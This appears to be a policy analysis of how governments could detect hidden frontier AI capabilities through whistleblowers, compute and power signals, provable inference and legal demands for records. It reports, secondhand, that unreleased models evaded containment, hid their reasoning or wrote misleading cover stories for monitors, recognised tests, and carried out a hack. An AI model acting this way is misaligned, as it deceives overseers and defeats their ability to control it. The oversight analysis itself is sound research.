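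Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As of June 2026, the bill had not moved past its referral to a Senate committee, according to Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792* (2025). That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which gave the protections a better chance of a vote. Neither version had become law by late August.

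The bill would protect employees and contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. The danger would not have to threaten 50 people or involve a violation of law. Courts have decades of experience applying the phrase in cases about federal employees.

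Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to added wording about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger, because an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. Any response, however superficial, would give the company a defense. They would also extend the bill to anyone with written permission to use a non-public system. Without that change, the six METR employees working inside Anthropic would probably have no protection against Anthropic, because it doesn't employ them.

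The bill's compensation could also be too low for employees with valuable shares. Suppose an engineer on a $400,000 salary loses her job, forfeits $2 million in shares and wins her case a year later. Double back pay would give her $800,000, but she would have lost $2.4 million. She would be $1.6 million worse off unless the court also made the company pay for the shares, which the bill doesn't clearly require.

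The bill would only stop a company from enforcing a silencing agreement against someone who had already made a protected report. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to also penalize companies for imposing such agreements. Financial regulators can already punish companies for agreements that impede reports to them, and one such case in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty.

### The trade-secret immunity

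The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 removes some of the legal risk for people who talk to officials. Under the Act, nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity extends to contractors and consultants, whom SB 53 does not cover.

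The trade-secret immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or foreign officials, so it wouldn't protect a message to the EU AI Office. Prosecution for using an official European channel seems unlikely, but any careful lawyer would worry about the heavier penalties for helping a foreign government. The immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into restricted files to collect evidence. And because it refers only to trade-secret law, a company might still sue for breach of contract.

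### A jump in capability with no violation

Suppose an engineer who maintains training software at a California developer sees results showing that a new model can finish research projects in an afternoon that take her colleagues a month. The company hasn't announced the model. It has broken no law and harmed no one, but she thinks the government should know about the model.

| Protection | Would it cover her report? |
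|---|---|
| SB 53's clause on danger | Only if she is a covered employee and reasonably believes the jump creates a catastrophic risk |
| California's general whistleblower law | No, because she has no violation to report |
| Federal trade-secret immunity | No, for the same reason |
| EU directive | No, unless she suspects a breach of EU law |
| Proposed federal act | Possibly, if she can identify a substantial and specific danger |

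The first row is harder to satisfy than it looks because SB 53's list of catastrophic risks leaves out AI research automation. She would have to explain how the new model might, for example, escape the company's control. A jump in hacking skill could also be hard to fit under the list. LawAI notes that an attack directed by a human doesn't count, however large it is.

A worker might be better protected in New York, where the general whistleblower law, unlike California's, protects contractors and covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But the worker would still need to identify a danger, and reporting only that a model is much better than the last one would not meet that requirement.

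So no existing law clearly protects an employee who reports only the jump. LawAI quotes a 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity" while many AI risks were still unregulated.

A lawyer would probably tell the engineer to look for a violation connected to the jump. For example, the company may have told the public that its models were far below a danger threshold, although she has seen evidence that one had passed it. Or its framework may promise a risk assessment that nobody has done. She could report either violation under California's general law, and the trade-secret immunity would cover the details an official needed to understand it.

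Securities law may give employees another way to report. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that AI staff can seek protection under Dodd-Frank, the 2010 financial reform law, if a listed company violates securities law. Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its warning threshold for AI research. An employee with evidence that the company already knew it had met the threshold might be able to report this to the securities regulator, even if nobody was in danger.

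Laws that protect employees only when they warn of danger give them a reason to describe every advance as dangerous, which makes their reports harder for officials to assess. Requiring developers to report large jumps in capability would help, because hiding a jump would then be a violation, and an employee could report it without having to claim that the jump was dangerous.

### What staff have revealed

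The most informative disclosure so far went to the press. Mills's November 2026 Axios story about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

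Public resignations have revealed less about particular models. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, writing on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Fortune (2026) reported Coxon's view that staff at OpenAI, his previous employer, hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

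Other researchers left Anthropic and Google for METR the same month. Such moves could help regulators less visibly, because former insiders know which records a developer keeps and which questions its managers would find awkward. They can use that experience without revealing secrets.

### How far to believe them

Mills had two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, but they may not all have been independent. People in the same company hear the same rumors, and some of the people she spoke to about the debates worked elsewhere. Her story also included no test scores for the unreleased models, so a regulator couldn't have used it to measure the gap between internal and public models.

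Outside evidence supports part of the account. One of Anthropic's mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, unsolved for more than 150 years, that was produced with a research version of Claude the public couldn't use. This is good evidence that internal models were far ahead of public ones. Unreleased models also carried out the hack of Hugging Face, which is good evidence that a developer could fail to contain one. The claim about cover stories is harder for outsiders to check because the evidence is in the companies' own logs.

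Employees who own shares may also gain if investors believe that their company has extraordinary technology, although claiming that the technology is too dangerous to sell tends to lower the company's valuation. Coxon told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would vest, so he had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but they seem unlikely to have been his motive because he criticized that company.

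Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. He described models recognizing that they were being tested as "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A regulator should give that observation more weight than his forecast of human extinction, since he saw it himself and officials could check it against test records.

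Some accounts give officials almost nothing to check. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". CNN (2026) found only vague references to Anthropic in the letter. The company replied that Sharma had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards. This reply helps readers judge how much he would have known, but it doesn't address his remark that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

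In the replies Mills quoted, neither company denied having much stronger internal models or trouble controlling them. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more security work. The lack of a denial is weak evidence, because companies often avoid discussing unreleased products. But the delay was specific, and an official could ask when it happened, which model it affected and what had worried the company.

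## Evidence gathered from outside the company

Some evidence about a developer doesn't depend on its managers or staff. Training and running AI models takes chips, electricity, money and people, and much of this leaves records outside the company. Developers also publish results, some of which are better than any public model could produce. A regulator can gather some of this evidence without asking the company anything, but all of it could have an innocent explanation.

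| Signal | Who holds the data | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Chip makers, cloud companies, export officials | More customers, or stockpiling before a shortage |
| Data center power | Utilities, permit offices, satellite companies | Serving customers |
| Cloud records | Cloud companies | Serving customers, or routine experiments |
| Spending | Auditors, and investors if the company is listed | Higher chip prices |
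| Hiring | Job sites, visa offices | New products, or cost cutting |
| Leaks | Journalists | Rumor, or a source with a motive |
| Surprising results | Anyone who reads them | Expert help, better software or a large budget |

### Chips, electricity and cloud records

Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so officials could in principle ask them how many they sold and to whom. But developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which buy chips for many customers at once, so sales records often wouldn't show which developer uses the chips.

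Electricity use is harder to hide, because utilities know how much power a site draws and anyone can buy satellite pictures of its cooling equipment. In 2025, an environmental law group photographed xAI's data center in Memphis from the air with a thermal camera. The group counted 33 gas turbines giving off heat, more than twice the 15 for which the company had sought permits.

Power figures also give a rough limit on what a company could have trained. A 100-megawatt data center could run about 70,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which need about 1.4 kilowatts each once cooling and other equipment are included. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they do 2.8 × 10^19 a second and would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about 41 days.

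However, the data center could draw much the same power while answering customers' questions. Even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Sensors in the chips record power use and temperature, and researchers can often use these readings to tell training from other work. But the operator controls the software that reports the readings, and could falsify them.

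A cloud company knows more, because it can see which customer has which chips and for how long. Thousands of closely connected chips working together for weeks suggest a training run, while use that rises and falls with office hours suggests that the chips are serving customers. But some cloud companies are also major investors in the developers they serve, and when a developer has its own data centers, regulators have no outside provider to ask. The United States has also repealed its requirement that developers report large training runs, so federal officials have no routine declaration to compare with the cloud company's records. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that rules based on training computation depend on self-reporting, because nobody has a working technical method of verifying training.

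### Spending and hiring

An official could estimate a developer's own use of computing power by subtracting customers' use from the total, but the estimate would be very uncertain. Suppose the company buys 100 units, give or take 10, and customers use 60, give or take 12. That leaves 40 units for training and internal use. If the two errors are unrelated, they combine to √(10² + 12²), or about 16, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 24 to 56, and internal use could double without the official being able to tell.

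Outsiders can also follow hiring. Job advertisements are public, and the US Labor Department publishes job titles and salaries from employers' applications to hire skilled foreign workers. But these records are as ambiguous as a company's own staff numbers. A developer that stops advertising for junior engineers may be short of money rather than using AI to do their work.

### Why computing power says less about capability

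In pretraining, a model's performance improves fairly predictably as the developer adds computing power and data. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators came to rely on this predictability. Big training runs need scarce and expensive resources, so officials who tracked those resources could work out which companies to watch and roughly how large an advance to expect.

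Caputo was writing when pretraining seemed to be running short of good text. He cites one estimate that put the world's supply at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were already using around 15 trillion. His argument still holds if developers never reach that limit, because computing power becomes a worse guide as soon as a substantial part of progress comes from something else.

Better training methods are one such source, and an outsider counting chips wouldn't see them. They may explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which METR didn't attribute to faster growth in training computation.

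Developers can also get more from a trained model by using it more heavily. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic used an internal research model to translate Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Mathematicians had expected this to take several years, but several dozen AI agents finished in 11 days, writing 6 billion tokens and proving at least 29,500 intermediate theorems.

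The project probably didn't take much computation. If the model needed 200 billion operations per token, writing 6 billion tokens took 1.2 × 10^21 operations, which the 100-megawatt data center could do in 43 seconds. Even if the agents needed 100 times as much to reread their notes and the existing mathematics, the whole project would take that data center about 71 minutes, which is too short for anyone to have spotted it from an electricity bill.

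### Results that no public model could have produced

In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it for six weeks with an unreleased Claude, according to The News International's *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery* (2026). The full proof is written in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics, and reportedly runs to more than 250,000 pages. The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library have verified it.

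The proof is much stronger evidence of an undisclosed advance than a rise in electricity use, because it has few other possible explanations. One is that Alpöge did the hard part. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his note, in which he says that he guided the work to the right starting point but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His help clearly mattered, but many other excellent mathematicians had access to public models and none of them had found a proof.

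Officials should still be careful not to infer from an impressive result that a developer has a far better model. The Fermat project finished several years' work in 11 days, but SiliconANGLE reports that the internal model behind it was roughly as capable as Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's first attempt failed, and the breakthrough came when it gave Claude a free tool called Prove2Me, which helps AI agents decide what to do next.

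To tell these cases apart, a regulator could give the best public model the same starting ideas, tools and budget. The model would need to have been trained before the proof came out and have no internet access. If it failed repeatedly, the internal model was probably better. If it succeeded, the developer's advantage came from its mathematicians, its software or its willingness to spend money.

Expert opinion would have been a poor substitute for such a test. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one around 2035, though Mowshowitz cautions that many of them don't update their forecasts often. Claude itself did no better when the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked it about the chance of such an effort succeeding within 40 days. It answered 0.05%, and later said its biggest mistake was not treating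 the question as a hint that someone had already succeeded.

There had also been a public clue on August 10, when Anthropic announced in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased Claude had made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis says that all the "zeros" of a particular function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one line. Claude raised the minimum share known to lie on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%. An official who read this would have known, 102 days before Alpöge's announcement, that Anthropic had an unreleased model doing original mathematics. But Anthropic also said it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis, so the official might not have been very alarmed.

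It is less clear how strong the proof is as evidence about AI research automation. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of building better AI. The argument is convincing for tasks such as making training code run faster, where a computer can measure success in minutes. It is less convincing for choosing a research direction, because finding out whether the choice was good may take months and a large training run.

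Developers also choose which results to make public. They like to publish proofs, but they have reason to keep quiet about a better training method or a new way to hack into banks. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that a developer's models are unremarkable just because it hasn't published anything surprising.

### What a listed developer must tell investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, the day before Alpöge published his note, so the company now has duties to investors as well. Listed companies in the United States must file quarterly and annual reports that cover their finances, their main risks, and known trends likely to affect the business. They must also announce certain events, usually within four business days. These include completing a major acquisition or suffering a serious cyberattack, but not training a much better model.

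Outside these required disclosures, a company can usually stay silent. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that, under the main anti-fraud rule, investors can sue over an omission only if it makes the company's other statements misleading. EU law is stricter on paper, because companies listed there must publish price-sensitive information as soon as possible, but they can delay to protect a legitimate interest.

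US disclosure law also covers only "material" facts, roughly those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The Riemann proof shows how far these can differ from the facts that interest a regulator. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) reports that Alpöge messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a Sunday night to ask about announcing the result. That was four days before trading began, so people who bought shares in the offering did not know about a major mathematical result. Alpöge called the timing of his announcement "horrible" and denied that it was deliberate.

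The market's reaction gives little sign that investors would have cared about the proof. *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the shares fell to $76 the following Tuesday, below the offer price of $83. Investors were also worried about data center debt and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, so the fall doesn't show that they thought the proof was worthless. But it would help a lawyer argue that the proof wasn't material, and the lawyer could make the same argument about a dangerous capability that the company never planned to sell.

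Filings can still be informative. Anthropic's share-sale filing described the company as closer to its warning threshold for AI research than its public risk report in August had. The difference might be due to the time that passed between the two documents, or to the law, under which a company can be liable for a misleading statement in a share offering even if it didn't intend to mislead anyone.

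General warnings are less useful. *How do you price the end of the world?* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026), written before the offering, considered what risks Anthropic and OpenAI might have to list now that fear of AI destroying humanity had become mainstream. A company that lists every imaginable danger protects itself from lawsuits without telling officials which dangers have become more likely. Courts limit this tactic somewhat. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had learned of a software flaw exposing users' data and then told shareholders that its risks hadn't materially changed. Anthropic would similarly risk a lawsuit if it kept telling investors that it might meet the threshold after it knew it had.

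### How far a signal should change an official's mind

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a developer is hiding a large jump in capability. They then see a signal, such as an unusual rise in computing purchases, that appears in 60% of cases with a hidden jump and 15% of cases without one.

Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve a hidden jump, and the signal would appear in 60 of them. It would also appear in 135 of the other 900. Only 60 of the 195 cases with the signal would therefore involve a hidden jump, so seeing the signal raises the probability of one from 10% to about 31%. A second, independent signal with the same error rates would also appear in 36 of those 60 cases and in about 20 of the 135 without a jump, so seeing both signals raises the probability to 64%.

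If the first signal is absent, the probability of a hidden jump falls to about 5%, because 40 of the 805 cases without that signal would involve one.

These figures are invented, and officials couldn't replace them with good ones because nobody has a list of past hidden jumps to calculate error rates from. If the signal appeared in 30% of innocent cases instead of 15%, one signal would raise the probability to only 18%.

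Signals are also seldom independent. A developer that opens a new data center will buy chips, draw more power, spend more money and hire more people, whether or not it has a secret model. Suppose that, once purchases have risen, electricity use also rises in 90% of cases with a hidden jump and 80% of cases without one. Seeing both signals would then raise the probability to 33%, barely higher than after seeing one. An official who treated them as independent would estimate it at 64%.

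News stories can overlap in the same way. Mills published her report on unreleased models four days after Alpöge's note and cited his proof as an example of their power. Her sources knew other things as well, but an official who treated the proof and the story as separate evidence would count the proof twice. It would be better to look for signals with different causes, such as a rise in power use and an engineer's report of a new test score.

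Even a probability of 31% is useful if the next step takes little effort. Checking five developers every month means 60 checks a year. If six of them (10%) coincided with a hidden jump, the signal would appear in about four of those six and about eight of the other 54. Officials could easily ask the company a question after each of these 12 signals, but if they fined the company each time, they would be wrong about two times in three.

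### Undeclared sites and rigged tests

Nuclear inspectors have long had to deal with incomplete declarations. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked material and sites that countries had declared. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program, partly at Tuwaitha, a complex where they had been checking declared material for years. Checking the declarations more carefully wouldn't have revealed what Iraq had left out.

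The agency responded with the Additional Protocol. Countries that choose to sign it must supply much more information and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Depending on the evidence, the agency concludes either that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use or only that the declared material is. An AI regulator could similarly state whether it had checked only the models a developer declared or had also looked for others.

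Finding undeclared models would be harder than finding undeclared uranium. Enrichment leaves tiny particles that inspectors can pick up by wiping surfaces, sometimes years later. A model leaves no such residue, and its weights can fit on a few hard drives. Chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material, because officials could compare the number sold with the number in declared data centers. A large gap might point to a secret site, but a developer could also run an undeclared model at a declared site, much as Iraq carried out undeclared nuclear work at Tuwaitha.

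Volkswagen's diesel cars illustrate a different kind of omission, in which laboratory measurements were accurate but left out how the cars behaved on the road. The company installed software that detected an official emissions test, partly from the movement of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

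Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board. They published their results in May 2014, but Volkswagen offered other explanations until September 2015, when it admitted to regulators that it had used the software. By then, American officials were refusing to approve its new diesel models without a proper explanation.

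AI models can also recognize tests and behave differently during them, even if nobody designed them to. Officials could respond similarly, by comparing test results with records of the model's ordinary work. But the researchers in West Virginia could get the cars without Volkswagen's permission, whereas no outsider can rent an internal model. A regulator would therefore need access to the developer's records, and outside evidence could at most help justify asking for them.

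### Proving which model ran

Technical tools may partly solve some of these problems. In November 2026, Anthropic and several academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular reply came from a particular model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check whether companies comply with rules on the pace of AI development.

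The developer first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that identifies the model's weights without revealing them. For each reply, it can then produce a proof that the reply came from a model with those weights. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof without learning anything about the weights.

One weakness of testing by consent is that a developer can keep training a model after outsiders have tested it. Proving which version of a model is running would help, because an auditor could tell whether it is the version that outsiders evaluated or a modified one to which the results no longer apply. Participants in a workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026* took particular interest in this kind of proof.

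Proofs still take a lot of computing power. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that producing one took about 72 times as much as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The FlashProve team tested the prototype on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. The team also proved mathematically that the protocol is sound, but doesn't promise that the code matches the protocol exactly.

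Proving every reply would take 72 times the normal computation, which is impractical, but a regulator could ask for proofs of a random sample. Suppose the developer logs every reply and claims that one declared model wrote them all. If an undeclared model had written 1% of them, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of its replies about 95% of the time, and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof that the declared model wrote it. Proving 0.1% of all replies would add about 7% to the total computation.

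However, the sample can only include logged replies. FlashProve can show that a declared model wrote a reply, but it can't show that no other model was running elsewhere. It also doesn't measure what the model can do or what staff use it for. To establish that the log is complete, officials would need a trustworthy count of the developer's chips and an account of what each one was doing.

The tools for checking from outside which models a developer is running are not ready. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that some recent Nvidia chips can already support credible claims about computations without revealing the underlying data, but only at limited scale and for work that isn't very sensitive. A frontier developer's internal research is among the most sensitive commercial computing. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty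 to pause training today would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Satellites can help confirm that a data center is idle, but they can't show which models it is running, which a regulator needs to know if it lets developers keep working.

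## Legal limits on what a government can demand

Outside evidence can give officials a reason to ask for a developer's records, but the developer can challenge the demand in court. Suppose a state's AI regulator orders a frontier developer to submit its internal models' test scores every month and to let officials into its offices one day a year without warning. Neither California's law nor New York's requires this. The developer's lawyers could argue that the regulator lacks the authority, that the visit is an unlawful search, that the reports are compelled speech and that the scores are trade secrets. They would probably fail to block the demand for scores if the legislature had drafted the law carefully. The visit would be harder to defend, at least if officials arrived without a warrant.

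### Authority and the 2023 reporting order

A US federal agency can demand only what a statute passed by Congress authorizes, as Mark and Scher (2025) stress in their survey of the constitutional and administrative law on AI regulation. Two Supreme Court rulings have made vague statutes less useful to agencies. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

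The federal reporting duty of 2023, created by President Biden's Executive Order 14110, rested on the Defense Production Act, a general statute that Congress passed during the Korean War to steer industry toward military needs. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* says companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" their training of large models, how they secured that training, who held the weights, and how the models performed when testers tried to make them misbehave. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, which California later adopted. Companies that only intended to train such a model also had to report, so officials could have learned of a model before it existed. Companies did not have to report how their staff used a model once they had it.

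The Commerce Department said it had begun requiring reports by late January 2024, but gave few details. That September it proposed a rule for quarterly reports, which it never finalized. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and, in a second order, told officials to review everything the government had done under the first.

Revoking the order left the statute in place. Section 705 lets the president gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so a future president could try to require reports again. LawAI thought the public arguments against the 2023 order were legally dubious, but noted that the order was unusual because it required reports indefinitely. The Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defense, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

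Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, are more skeptical, arguing that this part of the Act contains minor provisions for administering the rest, none of which covers forcing a company to submit a model for vetting. They also argue that using two other statutes, on economic emergencies and communications, would require interpretations that courts probably wouldn't accept. But vetting a model is a much bigger demand than asking for a report, and they accept that the Act lets officials take testimony and inspect a company's books. A single survey asking every frontier developer how its best internal model compares with its best public one would be close to what the Commerce Department has done before.

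Congress must also keep renewing the Act. Its 2019 renewal ran until September 2025. A bill to renew it again, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026), came out of committee in April 2026.

Export controls may give the government stronger authority. LawAI explains that under the current rules, showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. If the Commerce Department put the weights of frontier models on its control list, developers might need licenses before some of their own researchers could work with a new model, and the department could ask about the model in the application. This would indirectly create a reporting duty, and developers would surely fight it. But the government has already used an export-control directive to suspend Claude Fable 5.

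A state agency gets its authority from the state legislature. New York's AI office could try to use its rulemaking power to demand monthly scores without a new law. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such power, and neither state's act provides for unannounced visits.

### Searches, warrants and subpoenas

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal safety inspector without a warrant asked to inspect the working areas of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business, and the owner turned him away. The Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant, although the statute allowed inspections without one.

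However, the Court made the warrant easy to get. An inspector can show a judge that the visit follows a neutral plan, and doesn't need evidence that the company has done anything wrong. An AI regulator could plan to visit every large developer once a year, in random order. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise.

Officials can inspect businesses in a few "closely regulated" industries without a warrant. *New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a Brooklyn junkyard where police found stolen vehicles during a routine inspection. The Court upheld the inspection and set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit when officials come, where they go and what they look for, so that it is an adequate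 substitute for a warrant.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made this exception harder to use. The city had let police read hotels' guest registers on demand and made it a crime to refuse. The Court struck this down, noting that it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels didn't qualify, partly because nothing inherent in running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

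A state could argue that training frontier models poses such a risk. It could also cite *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), in which the Court said that a long history of regulation can't be the only test, because officials could then never inspect a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. Developers would reply that California's law has been in force for less than a year and mostly requires paperwork. Developers have the better argument for now. A state would gain little by litigating the question, since a warrant also allows a surprise visit and is much faster to get than a constitutional ruling.

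A regulator can demand records more easily than it can demand entry to a company's premises. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about reports the Federal Trade Commission demanded from salt producers, the Court allowed an agency to seek information "just because it wants assurance" that a company is obeying the law. The agency must have authority for the inquiry, its demand must not be too vague, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The company must also have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing, which the Los Angeles hotels didn't have. A regulator worried that logs might disappear in the meantime could order the developer to preserve them.

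California's Attorney General can already issue investigative subpoenas. If an employee reported that a developer had lied about how dangerous its internal models were, the Attorney General could use one to demand those models' test scores.

A duty to report every month, without any particular investigation, is more open to legal challenge. In 2019, a federal judge in Manhattan blocked a New York City law that required Airbnb and similar companies to hand over data on all their local listings each month. The judge thought that demanding so much data from a whole industry, with no end date, was probably an unreasonable search. A developer would cite this case, but the city wanted records about thousands of private individuals, and a table of scores for a few models contains no personal information.

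### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make a company speak, and courts usually treat a mandatory report as speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three levels of review, and the level a court chooses often decides the case.

| Level of review | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
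| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* review | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

The two easier tests apply only to commercial speech. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let the state require him to add that they might still owe court costs. For years, most factual disclosure laws passed this test. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), however, the Court ruled against a California law that required anti-abortion pregnancy clinics to post notices about state services, including abortion.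 The notices were factual, but the Court said abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* is closer to AI reporting. It required social media companies to report to California's Attorney General on how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, and the Attorney General would publish the reports. In 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California acknowledged that the reports didn't easily fit the definition of commercial speech, since they weren't advertisements and companies had no economic motive to provide them. It applied *Zauderer* anyway and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed in 2024. It applied strict scrutiny because the reports made companies take positions on fraught political topics, though it suggested that a state could require companies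 to disclose their existing policies.

A November 2026 ruling by the same court seems to favor rules that require developers to disclose test scores. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws, the court let the state require large companies to publish the greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), it treated these figures as commercial speech because they were factual, came from the company's own operations and bore on investors' decisions. But it found that the state probably couldn't make companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish assessments of how climate change might affect their business. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains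 that the assessments required predictions about uncertain events, such as future laws and lawsuits, and value judgments on a contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and the challengers can still try to overturn the part they lost.

By this reasoning, a state could probably require Anthropic to report how its Model 2 scored on a test of research ability. Requiring the company to say how likely Model 2 is to cause a catastrophe would be legally riskier. California's SB 53 may partly avoid this problem for risks from internal use, because it asks developers to summarize assessments they have already made.

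An internal model raises a further difficulty because it isn't for sale. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries help the public choose between models on the market. A state couldn't make that argument about a model the public can't use. It could instead argue that investors care how good the developer's unreleased models are. The appeals court in *Sanchez* rejected the argument that California should have limited emissions reports to publicly traded companies.

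Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The company appealed and filed its opening brief in May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could nullify other disclosure laws. New York is under a different appeals court, which applied *Zauderer* when restaurants challenged a rule on posting calorie counts, so the same demand might survive a challenge more easily there.

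Keeping the reports confidential would help, because a developer that sends figures to an official doesn't have to repeat the state's message to its customers. But the First Amendment would still apply. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped California from collecting charities' donor lists, even though the state had promised to keep them private. It did so partly because the state had hardly ever used the lists. The comparison is loose, since developers have no donors to protect, but a regulator should be able to show that somebody reads the scores. The Ninth Circuit also applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that companies report confidentially to the Attorney General on online risks to children. Those reports asked companies for their opinions about harm. A confidential table of figures wouldn't require developers to give such opinions or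 to repeat the state's message to customers.

### Trade secrets and public records

Trade secrecy rarely stops a regulator from seeing information, but it limits what the regulator can do with it. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to sell its pesticides, and objected when a new law let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay if it destroys their value.

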